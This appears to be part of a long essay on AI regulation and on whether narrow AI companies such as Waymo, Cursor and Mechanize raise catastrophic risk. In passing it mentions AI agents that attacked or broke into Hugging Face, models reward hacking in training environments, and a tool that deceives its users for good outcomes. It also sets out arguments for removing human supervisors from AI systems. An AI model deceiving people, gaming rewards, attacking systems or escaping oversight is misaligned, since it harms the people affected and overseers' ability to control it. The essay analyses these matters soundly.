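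A year later, SB 53 gave Anthropic much of what it had wanted. Companies decide what goes in their own frameworks and have 15 days instead of 72 hours to report most incidents, and the law does not protect contractors who report dangers. It lacks the special liability for catastrophes that was central to Anthropic's 2024 proposal, but Anthropic still supported the bill. It told the committee that without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes and disclose less.

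This record fits a company that openly prefers light rules, with few duties beyond honesty and disclosure, rather than one that secretly opposes all regulation. Samin's broader complaint, that Anthropic does not push for rules strong enough to slow everyone down, was therefore well founded when he made it. His claims about private lobbying are harder to judge. He says that Anthropic's representatives opposed mandatory safety frameworks in meetings with European officials, and that Jack Clark urged a member of Congress in December 2024 to override state AI laws. If these claims are true, the company was less helpful than its letters suggest.

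### New York's RAISE Act and California's audit laws

In 2025, the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than SB 53. The version that first reached the governor gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency rules and up to $30 million for later ones, according to the committee's comparison with SB 53.

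Clark publicly objected that New York could impose fines of several million dollars for minor, technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. Samin calls this a lie, because the bill covered only models that took more than $100 million of computing power to train. Clark was right about the maximum fines, though a supporter of the bill replied that courts usually reserve them for severe violations. His point about smaller companies was misleading, since few companies can spend $100 million on training one model, but whether he lied depends on what he believed. The final version of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq.

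California legislators had dropped audits from SB 53. But in September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that set standards for outside audits and assessments of AI systems, as MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how independent organisations can check AI systems against state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. These laws could make audits more trustworthy, but setting standards for auditors is a smaller step than requiring every large developer to hire one.

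Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was leading because Washington was unable or unwilling to act, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. In 2024, OpenAI asked California to leave the matter to the federal government, while Anthropic predicted that Congress would be too slow. Two years later, Anthropic's view looks better than OpenAI's.

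### Political spending

The industry also spends on elections. Government Technology reported in 2025 that tech companies had put millions of dollars into super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, to help candidates friendly to the industry. The best known of these in AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Anthropic, on the other side, gave $40 million to Public First Action.

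The AI boom is funding both sides of the debate over regulation, although these sums cover different periods and money does not translate directly into votes. Anthropic's gift counts in its favour if it makes strong laws more likely than they would be without the company. But if Anthropic's success helped make AI investors richer and more determined to resist regulation, some of the gift only offsets harm the company helped cause.

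### Pacing the frontier

In 2026, some of the same companies began to talk about slowing the whole industry down. Three documents matter most:

| Document | Main proposal | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter with more than 1,300 signatures | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI | Nothing |
| Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", 12 September | Outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation | Nothing by law, but Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators |
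| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company | Nothing by law |

The signatories of the open letter asked for the means to slow AI down, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. Those means would still matter, because governments cannot enforce a limit on AI development without a way to check that companies are obeying it. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. Kimura said much the same of OpenAI's proposals for California.

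Sam Altman supported Amodei's call and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

A chief executive gives up very little by agreeing with an essay. The promise about evaluators matters more, because outside evaluators working within a company could reveal a secret race, though they would not slow it by themselves. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic shows that such access can produce useful findings. But the study is weak evidence that the September promise changed anything, because METR must have started it before Amodei published his essay.

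Donald Trump signed the Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit. An external auditor might find unsafe practices, but the Accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development, as Li Gan points out. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The federal government has so far been unwilling to impose a common limit, even for companies that sincerely want one.

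Anthropic's November delay went beyond what the Accord requires, but it left the company's rivals free to continue at full speed.

### Warnings against money and prestige

People inside the companies have told governments that AI could cause a catastrophe, and officials seem to have listened to some extent. In his veto message, Newsom accepted that the state could not wait for a disaster before acting, and a year later he signed SB 53. But he may have learned of the danger from academics and campaigners too. Nonprofits sponsored SB 53, and a large coalition including trade unions and AI safety groups supported it.

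The companies' success also gives politicians reasons not to act. Lehane argued that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese companies, and compared such rules to regulations that could have hampered America in the Space Race. Politicians who accept this argument may fear a slowdown more than the technology, and the argument becomes more persuasive as AI companies contribute more to the economy.

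OpenAI's request for stronger rules in California suggests that an accident can do more than years of warnings to make a company seek regulation. The company had feared catastrophic AI since it was founded, yet it asked for compulsory monitoring only after its own agents had attacked another company. It may have learned from the attack, or it may have wanted to reassure regulators and investors and make its rivals share the cost of monitoring.

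Successive drafts of bills and records of who met whom could help separate the effect of the companies' warnings from that of their money and prestige. If the warnings made restraint more likely, legislators who heard them should have kept stricter provisions than similar legislators who did not. If money and prestige made restraint less likely, strict provisions should have disappeared after the companies or their allies objected. SB 53 lost its audits and its larger fines, which fits the second pattern, though the committee did not link those cuts to any particular company.

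A bill that made Amodei's proposals compulsory, with penalties large enough to hurt the companies financially, would be a better test of whether they mean what they now say about pacing. Companies that praised his essay would have to support the bill, oppose it or ask for amendments, and the public could compare their letters about the bill with their earlier speeches.

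## What makes an AI company narrow?

The commenter who called every frontier company net negative also said that narrow AI companies are probably net positive. Testing the second claim requires deciding which companies are narrow. That is difficult because people use the word to describe a model, a product or a company's goals, and a company can be narrow in one of these senses and general in another.

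### Models, products and aims

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) calls a model narrow if its developers trained it for one task or a few and would have to retrain it for others. A general-purpose model can do many things that nobody trained it to do. The range of tasks a narrow model can do is also easier to predict. A top chess program may play moves that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and the model developed abilities that its developers had neither intended nor expected.

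Predicting text well takes many different skills, so training a language model for that one task produces a general system. Aguirre therefore thinks it is misleading to call language models narrow too, as some people do, because all they do is predict words.

A product can be much narrower than the model it uses. Elicit helps researchers find and summarise scientific papers, but it relies largely on other companies' general language models, which can also write poems or fix computer programs.

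Frontier companies also build narrow models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, and according to Aguirre it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power that GPT-4 did. But DeepMind's stated mission is to solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else. It built AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, and later MuZero, which taught itself several games. Aguirre lists MuZero as general-purpose. For a company with DeepMind's aim, a narrow model can be a step towards a general one. By contrast, a startup that built AlphaGo to sell to Go players would be a narrow company.

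The favourable claim describes companies by their products and aims but does not specify which models they use. Most of the companies that are hard to classify, such as Elicit, put a general model inside a narrow product.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky proposed distinguishing AI systems by what they do with their answers. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to the driver, who can ignore it. He made the distinction while criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to pursue goals of its own. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his criticism.

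In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by working out which action scores best on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then shows a person the action and its likely results, while an agent carries it out. He thought programmers could nearly always separate working out the action from carrying it out. He also saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its user, since nothing in its instructions would reward deception. In his view, even an AGI would be far safer as a tool, and it could help people work out how to make agents safe.

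Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that showing a plan to a person gives little protection if the person cannot understand it. A chess computer may recommend a pawn move, but its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. An advanced tool might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold as predicted. If developers rewarded the tool for good outcomes instead of accurate explanations, it might give people false information because believing it would lead to a good outcome.

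The protein example is less worrying now that AlphaFold exists. Researchers cannot follow its calculations either, but they can test a predicted shape in the laboratory. A narrow tool is often easier to check because its answers are all of one kind and people can track how often they are right. They cannot do this for a plan that a general system proposes only once.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, factory robots move by themselves, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. This counts against Karnofsky's belief that software naturally takes the form of tools, and suggests that acting without approval is not enough to make software a threat to humanity. The line between tools and agents is also a poor guide to which companies are narrow, because a driverless taxi is an agent that does only one job, while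 ChatGPT in 2022 mostly answered questions but could discuss almost any subject.

Karnofsky later gave the distinction less weight. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled once thinking it might explain why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the risks, but he changed his mind as he got to know the field better.

### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing range of services rather than as a single mind-like agent. Each service would do certain tasks, and together they would eventually do nearly everything people want done, including developing new services. He called this comprehensive AI services. In a 2018 talk published on the Effective Altruism website, he explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role in this term as "general" does in AGI. Agents would be among the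 products of this technology but not central to it.

If Drexler is right, many narrow companies could together provide what people expect from AGI, even if none tried to build it. He thought a collection of services would be easier to control than one powerful agent, because people could limit what each service knows and have some services check others. But he warned that the services could empower bad actors and make it easier to build dangerous agents.

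Drexler thought automating AI research was the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. Many specialised tools could each take over part of the research, without any single system having to rewrite its own code. A company that automates one small part of AI research therefore deserves more suspicion than one that automates an equally small part of music production.

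Language models have made Drexler's picture partly right. People use AI as a set of services, such as translation, summarising and programming, but a single general model can provide all of them. A startup can adapt such a model to one task without training anything from scratch, so narrow products have become much easier to make than narrow models.

Drexler's example of a safe service was translation. An AI system could translate better than any person, and know a great deal about the world, while still doing nothing except translate. That is plausible for the product, but research on translation also produced one of the most important advances towards general AI. Google's researchers were working on translation when they developed the transformer, the design behind the GPT models.

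### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre locates the danger where autonomy, generality and intelligence combine. Autonomy means acting without much supervision, generality means handling a wide range of tasks, and intelligence means doing them well. He notes that only humans currently combine all three at a high level, and he suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". His examples show how systems can lack one or two of them:

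| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding bot | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo | Low | Low | High |
| Trustworthy but limited personal assistant | High | High | Low |
| Driverless car | High | Low | High, at driving |
| Expert system that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| Full AGI | High | High | High |

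Aguirre wants the law to hold developers strictly liable for systems that combine all three properties, meaning that they would pay for any harm even if nobody proved them careless. They could avoid this by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could reliably control it. He would also cap any model's computation at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second when people use it.

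He doesn't claim that everything outside the danger zone is safe. A chainsaw is a tool and can still hurt people, though its dangers are more manageable than a pet tiger's. Improving a system in one respect also tends to improve it in the others. In particular, it may be hard to build a very general and intelligent system that nobody could easily turn into an agent.

Driverless cars show how a narrow task can require broad knowledge. Aguirre says fairly small models can drive with reasonable reliability, but driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive understanding of the real world. For instance, a car has to know what to do when a police officer waves it through a red light. A company that wants its car to drive better may therefore have to teach the model more about things other than driving.

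Many possible systems also fall between AlphaFold and a general chatbot. A developer could spend half its computing budget on general training and half on making the model excellent at a few tasks. Aguirre counts some products that use general models, including advanced coding assistants and research tools, as "Tool AI" that people should keep building. He thinks a tool can be fairly general if people reliably control it.

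### Pressure on tools to become agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that tools will not remain tools, partly because waiting for people is expensive. If people approve every action, their share of the time limits how much a faster AI can help:

**largest possible speedup = 1 ÷ share of the time that people take**

If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the AI can make the system more than twice as fast. A rival that removes the supervisor has no such limit. As the AI improves, people take up a larger share of the remaining time, so a company gains more by removing them.

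People may also stop adding anything useful. In advanced chess, where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, human players mainly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human errors were deciding more and more games, including slips such as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, when to look for more and how long to work on a problem. Statisticians get a similar advantage when they can stop a trial as soon as the result is clear, since they may need only a fraction of the participants in a trial of fixed size. An agent can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool on any task.

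One reply is that most of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed collection of text, and that turning this predictive tool into a chatbot or an agent takes comparatively little extra training. This describes the models of 2022 better than those of 2026. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, has become important enough that OpenAI's pauses in August mainly affected that kind of training.

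Drexler separated tactical tasks from strategic ones and argued that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. A trading firm cannot wait for a person to approve each order, but people there have time to decide which markets to enter. He also thought human oversight adds value to design work, because clients know things about what they want that the AI does not.

Aguirre relies more on law, since liability and limits on computing power could make a dangerous agent less profitable than a controllable tool. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

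Frontier companies have mostly behaved as Gwern predicted. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that the companies are trying to make their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from that effort.

The prediction matters less for narrow companies, because a tool can become an agent without becoming general. Gwern observes that people who use Google Maps would rather reach their destination without driving than get good directions. Waymo sells that service, and its cars are agents that only drive. Commercial pressure is a bigger concern for a company whose customers would also pay it to do their other work.

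### Habryka's test

Oliver Habryka judged startups more by what they bet on than by how their AI works. In his view, the few harmful ones usually bet on very powerful AGI or on "accelerating AI-driven R&D". He presumably meant research on AI itself, since he was worried about AGI arriving sooner, though the phrase could literally include AI that designs drugs.

In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, he considered whether Elicit was bringing AGI much closer, making the takeoff period more abrupt or using up the goodwill that political coordination needs. He did not think it was doing any of these, but he still found it unclear whether the company was good or bad overall.

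The test's weakness is that a bet depends partly on intention. A company can speed up AI research without planning to, by selling a popular product. It can also describe its plans differently to investors and to people worried about AI. An outsider can learn more by looking at four things that leave evidence.

The most basic criterion is what the company trains. Aguirre proposes requiring developers to report any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and the strictest rules in California's SB 53 start at 10²⁶. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took about 2 × 10²⁰, or 1/50,000 of the lower threshold. A company that trains no models also falls below both thresholds, but it may still give its customers access to a frontier model.

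A narrow company's methods can spread even if its models do not. Its published papers and the jobs its staff take when they leave give some idea of whether developers of general AI can use what it learns. This is hard to judge in advance. The transformer, for example, was introduced for machine translation and later became the basis of general-purpose language models. A company that keeps its methods secret passes on less, at least until its researchers move elsewhere.

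The effect on AI research depends on who the customers are and how much of a researcher's work the product affects. The reasoning behind Gwern's argument about human supervisors also gives an upper limit here:

**largest speedup of research = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work that the product affects)**

Suppose an AI researcher spends 10% of the working day reading papers and 60% programming. A tool that made reading instantaneous would speed up the research by at most 11%, while one that made programming instantaneous could make it 2.5 times as fast. These percentages are invented, but they show why a coding tool could matter much more than a reading tool.

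A narrow company may not stay narrow, so the direction of its growth matters. A music company can grow by finding more musicians, but a company that automates one part of office work will be tempted to automate the next, and may eventually need a general agent. Such plans often appear in job advertisements and investor presentations before they appear in a product.

### Six companies

These criteria give very different results across six well-known companies. The table describes Cursor as independent because it still was at the time of the discussion.

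| Company and product | What it trains | Where its methods could spread | Effect on AI research | Likely growth | Opinions in the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs, drug design | Models of proteins and other molecules | Biology and chemistry | Little or none | More stages of drug design | Not mentioned |
| Waymo, driverless taxis | Driving models | Robots | Little or none | More cities and vehicles | Not mentioned |
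| Midjourney, images | Image and video models | Other image and video models | Very little | Longer videos and simulated scenes | Habryka: good for the world. Another participant: neutral or debatable |
| Suno, music | Music models | Other audio models | Very little | More tools for musicians | Habryka: good for the world. Another participant: neutral or debatable |
| Elicit, research papers | Relies largely on other companies' models | Other research assistants | Some, by saving reading time | More of the research process | Habryka: not much harm, but unclear overall |
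| Cursor, programming | Some coding models, alongside frontier companies' models | Other coding agents | Direct, because AI researchers write code | Longer tasks with less supervision | One participant: neutral or debatable |

Suno fits the favourable claim best. Even a perfect music generator would hardly help an AI researcher, and the company can grow a lot without leaving music. Midjourney is similar, but models that simulate realistic scenes could eventually help train robots or other agents.

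Isomorphic and Waymo are narrow in what they sell, but both belong to Alphabet, which also owns Google DeepMind. Isomorphic began as an offshoot of DeepMind, and Demis Hassabis has led both. Alphabet as a whole is a frontier company. Isomorphic's own effect is best judged against a world in which DeepMind exists and Isomorphic doesn't. By that comparison, its drug models probably make little difference to AGI, though that could change if DeepMind used Isomorphic's profits to train larger models.

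The participant who sorted companies into positive, negative and debatable grouped Cursor with Midjourney and Suno because all three apply AI to a specific problem without generally making it more capable. That grouping is reasonable if capability means only what the models can do. But a company can also speed up AI progress by making the people who build models more productive, even if it doesn't improve any models itself. By that measure, Cursor belongs in a different group from Suno. Aguirre approves of coding assistants as controllable tools, but a controllable tool can still speed up AI progress.

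Cursor's effect is smaller than its popularity suggests if researchers would otherwise have used similar products. Frontier companies sell their own coding agents, and their staff can use internal models that Cursor's customers cannot. Cursor may therefore have brought AI-assisted programming forward by some months but have little effect on the current pace of AI research.

Elicit is harder to classify because it speeds up research in every field, including alignment. Habryka's uncertainty about it seems right. If most of its users are doctors and economists, its effect on AI is tiny. If AI researchers started using it to plan experiments as well as to find papers, it would come closer to the kind of company his test rules out.

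The objection that any AI startup draws investment into AI applies to all six companies. Habryka conceded that this effect might make Midjourney and Suno bad rather than good, though he still thought working for such companies could be net good.

### Waymo's crash record

The benefits of some narrow companies are measurable. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's cars, which had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel through January 2025, with human drivers in the same places, using crash rates for similar vehicles and roads. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes in which someone died or appeared to be seriously injured. They also had 96% fewer crashes between vehicles at intersections that led to a reported injury, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

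Waymo's staff did this analysis using the company's mileage data, but the crash records came from reports that US regulators require. The distance was too short to show much about deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one over the same distance. The comparison also leaves out how passengers would otherwise have travelled, and someone who takes a Waymo instead of a train may be no safer.

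The result is still good evidence that a narrow company can provide a large benefit without AGI. Aguirre expects most of what people want from AI to be possible without AGI too. He would give physicists and medical researchers powerful tools instead of replacing them, and he accepts that cures would then take longer to arrive, which he considers a real drawback. He also quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought GPT-4-generation language models could power 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth. But those models are general and came from frontier companies, so Webb's estimate supports stopping at a certain level of capability more than building only narrow AI.

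### Good for the world or good for safety

Waymo's crash record counts as a benefit to the world but not to AI safety, on which the company's net effect is probably about zero.

The two verdicts can also conflict because the possible harm is so large. Suppose a driverless car company saves 1,000 lives. If a catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth, raising its probability by 0.0000125 percentage points would cause 1,000 deaths on average. At the invented rate of 0.3 percentage points of risk per month of acceleration, bringing AGI forward by less than two minutes would add that much risk.

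Nobody could measure an effect that small, or even tell whether it was good or bad. The same company might delay AGI by two minutes because it employs engineers who would otherwise work at OpenAI. Trying to estimate such effects for every business would make it impossible to approve of anything, so it makes sense to ignore them unless someone can identify a specific way a company speeds up AI. There is an obvious candidate in Cursor's case, but not in Suno's.

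This is close to how Habryka thinks about ordinary companies. He thinks a technology startup can fairly easily be net positive, as long as reasonable people run it and it does not accelerate AI. He did not want a culture in which everything people do has to help with AI safety. When others pressed him, he agreed that building a company that is *substantially* good for safety is a very different problem.

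Which verdict matters depends on the decision. A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis should care mainly about crashes, jobs and traffic. Someone choosing a career to reduce risk from AI gains little from knowing that Waymo prevents injuries. They would need a reason to think working there does more for AI safety than the alternatives.

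## Can a narrow AI company still raise the risk?

A company with no plans to build AGI can still raise the risk of catastrophe in two ways. It can strengthen the frontier companies by supplying them with money, training material, staff or a finished product. It can also build a specialised system that is dangerous in itself.

### Fees for general models

Many narrow products run on general models rented from frontier companies. In 2025, the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot brought in about $1.2 billion, or 24%, of Anthropic's $5 billion in revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*, which cites VentureBeat. The $5 billion was probably an annual rate reached during the year, because Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.59 billion. Microsoft owns GitHub, so only part of the 24% came from a narrow company.

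Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives the company's revenue and operating losses, which add up to its costs. These costs rose from about $3.4 billion in 2024 to $12.7 billion in 2025, doubling roughly every six months. At that pace, having $1.2 billion less to spend would have delayed Anthropic's spending by about four weeks.

The true effect was probably smaller. Some of the money only paid for running the models behind the two products. Without Cursor, many programmers would have used Claude in some other way. Anthropic now sells them its own coding agent, Claude Code, which earns $2.5 billion a year according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). Investors could also have replaced the lost revenue, since Anthropic's revenue covered little more than a third of its costs in 2025. But investors were paying for growth, and much of it came from coding customers, so Anthropic might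 have found it harder to raise money without those customers.

By 2026, Anthropic relied more on customer fees overall, but less on any single customer. Its revenue of $16.3 billion covered 96% of its costs in the first half of the year. No customer provided more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months, and the five largest together provided about 25%. In the third quarter, 79% of revenue came from customers outside the top five, according to the research firm Sacra.

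More than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year. A startup that pays $100,000 covers about 1/340,000 of Anthropic's annual costs. By the same calculation as before, that payment brings the company's spending forward by about a minute.

Narrow startups matter more together, but they are still not the main source of the frontier companies' money. The Information tracks 34 leading AI startups with nearly $80 billion in combined annual revenue, of which Anthropic and OpenAI receive 89%. The other 32 earn less than $9 billion. If they spent all of that on Anthropic and OpenAI, they would provide about 12% of the two companies' revenue. This is only a rough guide, because startups can spend more than they earn and the count leaves out thousands of smaller ones.

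### Practice tasks for AI agents

A company that sells training material can have an effect out of proportion to its revenue. Frontier companies train agents by reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces called environments. One environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the agent has to build a table of revenue by region. The agent tries the task many times, a program grades each attempt, and the agent learns from the grades.

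Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at frontier companies, smaller AI developers and startups that make AI training environments for Epoch AI's newsletter. Good training tasks are hard to make. A model learns nothing from a task if it always succeeds or always fails, so several buyers wanted tasks that the model could complete at least 2–3% of the time at first. Interviewees worried more about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating.

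| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract with one customer | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. Even $1 billion would be only about 5% of the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic, apparently the largest buyer, spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments. Wing, an investment firm, backs an environment startup, so it has little reason to understate the market's size.

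Something can be a small share of spending and still be hard to do without. Barber and Denain call creating environments and tasks a key bottleneck, because more computing power achieves little without good tasks to train on. One supplier estimates that a frontier company uses about $2,400 of computing power to train on a single task, so a bad task can waste more money than it cost.

Investors seem to agree that the work matters. The training data company Mercor bought the environment maker Deeptune in July 2026, and its chief executive said that environments had become the main constraint on what models can learn. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion, double that of the previous October (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). In the same week, Bespoke Labs, a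 similar startup, raised $40 million from backers who included people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives a reason why suppliers might matter even more in future. Reed argues that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that most jobs leave no record it could practise on. For example, there is plenty of written advice about negotiating, but there are very few step-by-step records of real negotiations and their outcomes. If he is right, frontier companies will have to improve their models one field at a time. An ordinary business with detailed records of its own work could speed them up by selling those records, or slow them down by refusing. Reed admits that he makes his claims boldly and often flippantly, and he could be wrong about how well skills carry over from one field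 to another.

Frontier companies could replace any single environment supplier quite easily. They have many to choose from, and one founder told Barber and Denain that the companies had recently been building substantially more environments themselves. Replacing all the suppliers at once would be much harder, because the companies would have to move their own engineers to the work. An exclusive environment costs four to five times as much as one that the supplier can also sell to others. Selling the same environment to several companies helps those that are behind catch up, which may intensify the race.

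These products also have some value for safety. A grader that catches cheating discourages models from learning to cheat, and a company can use an environment to measure what a model can do. But a person at one startup estimated that customers asked for environments to train models 10–20 times as often as they asked for environments to measure them.

### Mechanize

Mechanize is the best-known environment supplier among people worried about AI risk. Its launch prompted the April 2025 discussion that contains the claim about narrow companies. Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI to start it. Within days, Dyos (2025) reported on the public reaction in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. In The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, Besiroglu said, "Our goal is to fully automate work."

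Mechanize is helping others build AGI, even though its product looks narrow and it does not train models itself. It sells environments, mostly for software engineering, to leading AI companies, and the engineer who builds each task has to work out what makes it hard for the best current models. The company's long-term goal is to enable "the automation of all valuable work in the economy", and an AI system that could do all that work would be AGI.

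Some critics felt betrayed because funders concerned about AI risk had supported Epoch AI, whose former staff were now speeding up AI. Others replied that Epoch had never been a safety organisation, and that the founders had openly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for years. This answers the charge of betrayal, but doesn't show that the company is harmless. One investor in Mechanize was less worried about economically useful AI than about a data centre full of AI geniuses. But environments that teach a model to write software also help to build the second kind of AI, because programming is such a large part of AI research.

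The founders published their own answer in October 2025. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue in four steps:

- Inventions arrive soon after they become possible. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886.
- Societies can give up a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one with quick and overwhelming advantages, such as nuclear weapons.
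- AI that replaces workers will beat AI that assists them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms.
- Full automation would bring great wealth and medical cures that could greatly extend people's lives, so it is better to hasten it than to delay it.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) disputes each step. A society can know of a useful invention and not use it, as when the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years until it could compete with fossil fuels. He says AI arrived early because of particular choices, including donations to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit. He also notes that Mechanize is trying to recruit engineers, which it would have little need to do if the outcome were fixed. Drago has a stake in the question too, as co-founder of the startup Workshop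 Labs. Kulveit says Mechanize's founders ignore the possibility that humanity will become better at making deliberate choices together.

The founders' defence can fail even if they are right about inevitability. They accept that bans and barriers can "delay the inevitable", and people who want more time for safety research are asking for such a delay. Their aluminium example also suggests that others could replace Mechanize's work within months or a year, which would make the acceleration small but not zero. The essay ends by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", so the founders believe they can affect the timing.

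Their defence therefore depends on the last step, that faster is better. At the invented rate of 0.3 percentage points of risk per month, bringing AGI forward by one day adds 0.01 points, or about 800,000 expected deaths. About 170,000 people die every day. Even if AGI ended all deaths as soon as it arrived, hastening it would save more lives than it took, on average, only if a month of acceleration added less than about 0.06 points of risk. The threshold would be lower if future generations counted too. The founders may believe the real figure is below that threshold, but their essay does not discuss the possibility that AI destroys humanity.

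### Cursor's path to SpaceX

Mechanize chose to work for the frontier companies from the start, whereas Cursor began as a tool for ordinary programmers. Anysphere, the startup that makes Cursor, was founded in 2022. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $100 million in early 2025 to more than $2 billion a year later, according to Techzine.

Cursor at first relied on other companies' models, but in October 2025 it released its own coding model, Composer. Barber and Denain list Cursor among the "neolabs", new companies that develop models, and point out that it can turn data from its users into training tasks. When a programmer accepts or rejects a suggested change, Cursor gets information that a frontier company might otherwise have to buy.

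SpaceX merged with xAI, Elon Musk's frontier company, in February 2026. In April, it proposed either to buy Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for $60 billion later in the year or to pay $10 billion for a partnership, according to The Free Press Journal. Anysphere was reportedly discussing an investment at a $50 billion valuation at the time. On 16 June, the companies signed a merger agreement that made Cursor a wholly owned subsidiary, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX to Acquire Cursor Maker Anysphere in $60 Billion AI Bet*, which cited SpaceX's regulatory filing.

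The purchase was part of an effort to expand SpaceX's frontier AI capabilities, according to GovCon Wire's *SpaceX to Acquire Cursor in $60B All-Stock Deal*. The Decoder reports that xAI had lost dozens of engineers and data training staff and wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding. Cursor's staff would replace some of the people xAI had lost, and Cursor would get access to SpaceX's large stock of chips. SpaceX paid in shares, which left its cash available for computing power.

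The sale may have sped up the race more than Cursor's fees did. It strengthened xAI, a frontier company that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave an F for safety. In Li Gan's race model, an extra competitor makes the others hurry. A struggling company that recovers could have a similar effect. xAI might have hired good engineers elsewhere, but it could not easily have found another coding business with so many users.

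Cursor's dependence on its suppliers probably encouraged it to train its own models. Anthropic supplied Cursor with models but also competed with it, and PitchBook puts Claude Code's share of the enterprise coding market at 54%. A company that competes with its supplier risks losing both its customers and its supplier. A music company faces less of this risk, because it can train its own music models and language model suppliers have little reason to replace it.

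Programming also has unusual strategic value. Buying Suno would give a frontier company a music business, whereas buying Cursor gave SpaceX engineers, users and training data for the skill that speeds up AI research most directly. Cursor is only one case, and narrow companies probably find it hardest to stay narrow in coding. But it shows that founders' intentions are poor evidence of a company's long-term effect, because a buyer may have different intentions.

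One proposed safeguard is for a startup to sell someone an option to buy the company for $1 billion. The founders would gain nothing from making it worth more than that, so they would have less reason to expand into general AI. But the option would not have protected Cursor from a frontier company. Whoever held the option could have bought a $60 billion business for $1 billion and sold it to SpaceX. The safeguard works only if the holder also cares about keeping the company narrow.

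### Investors and skilled staff

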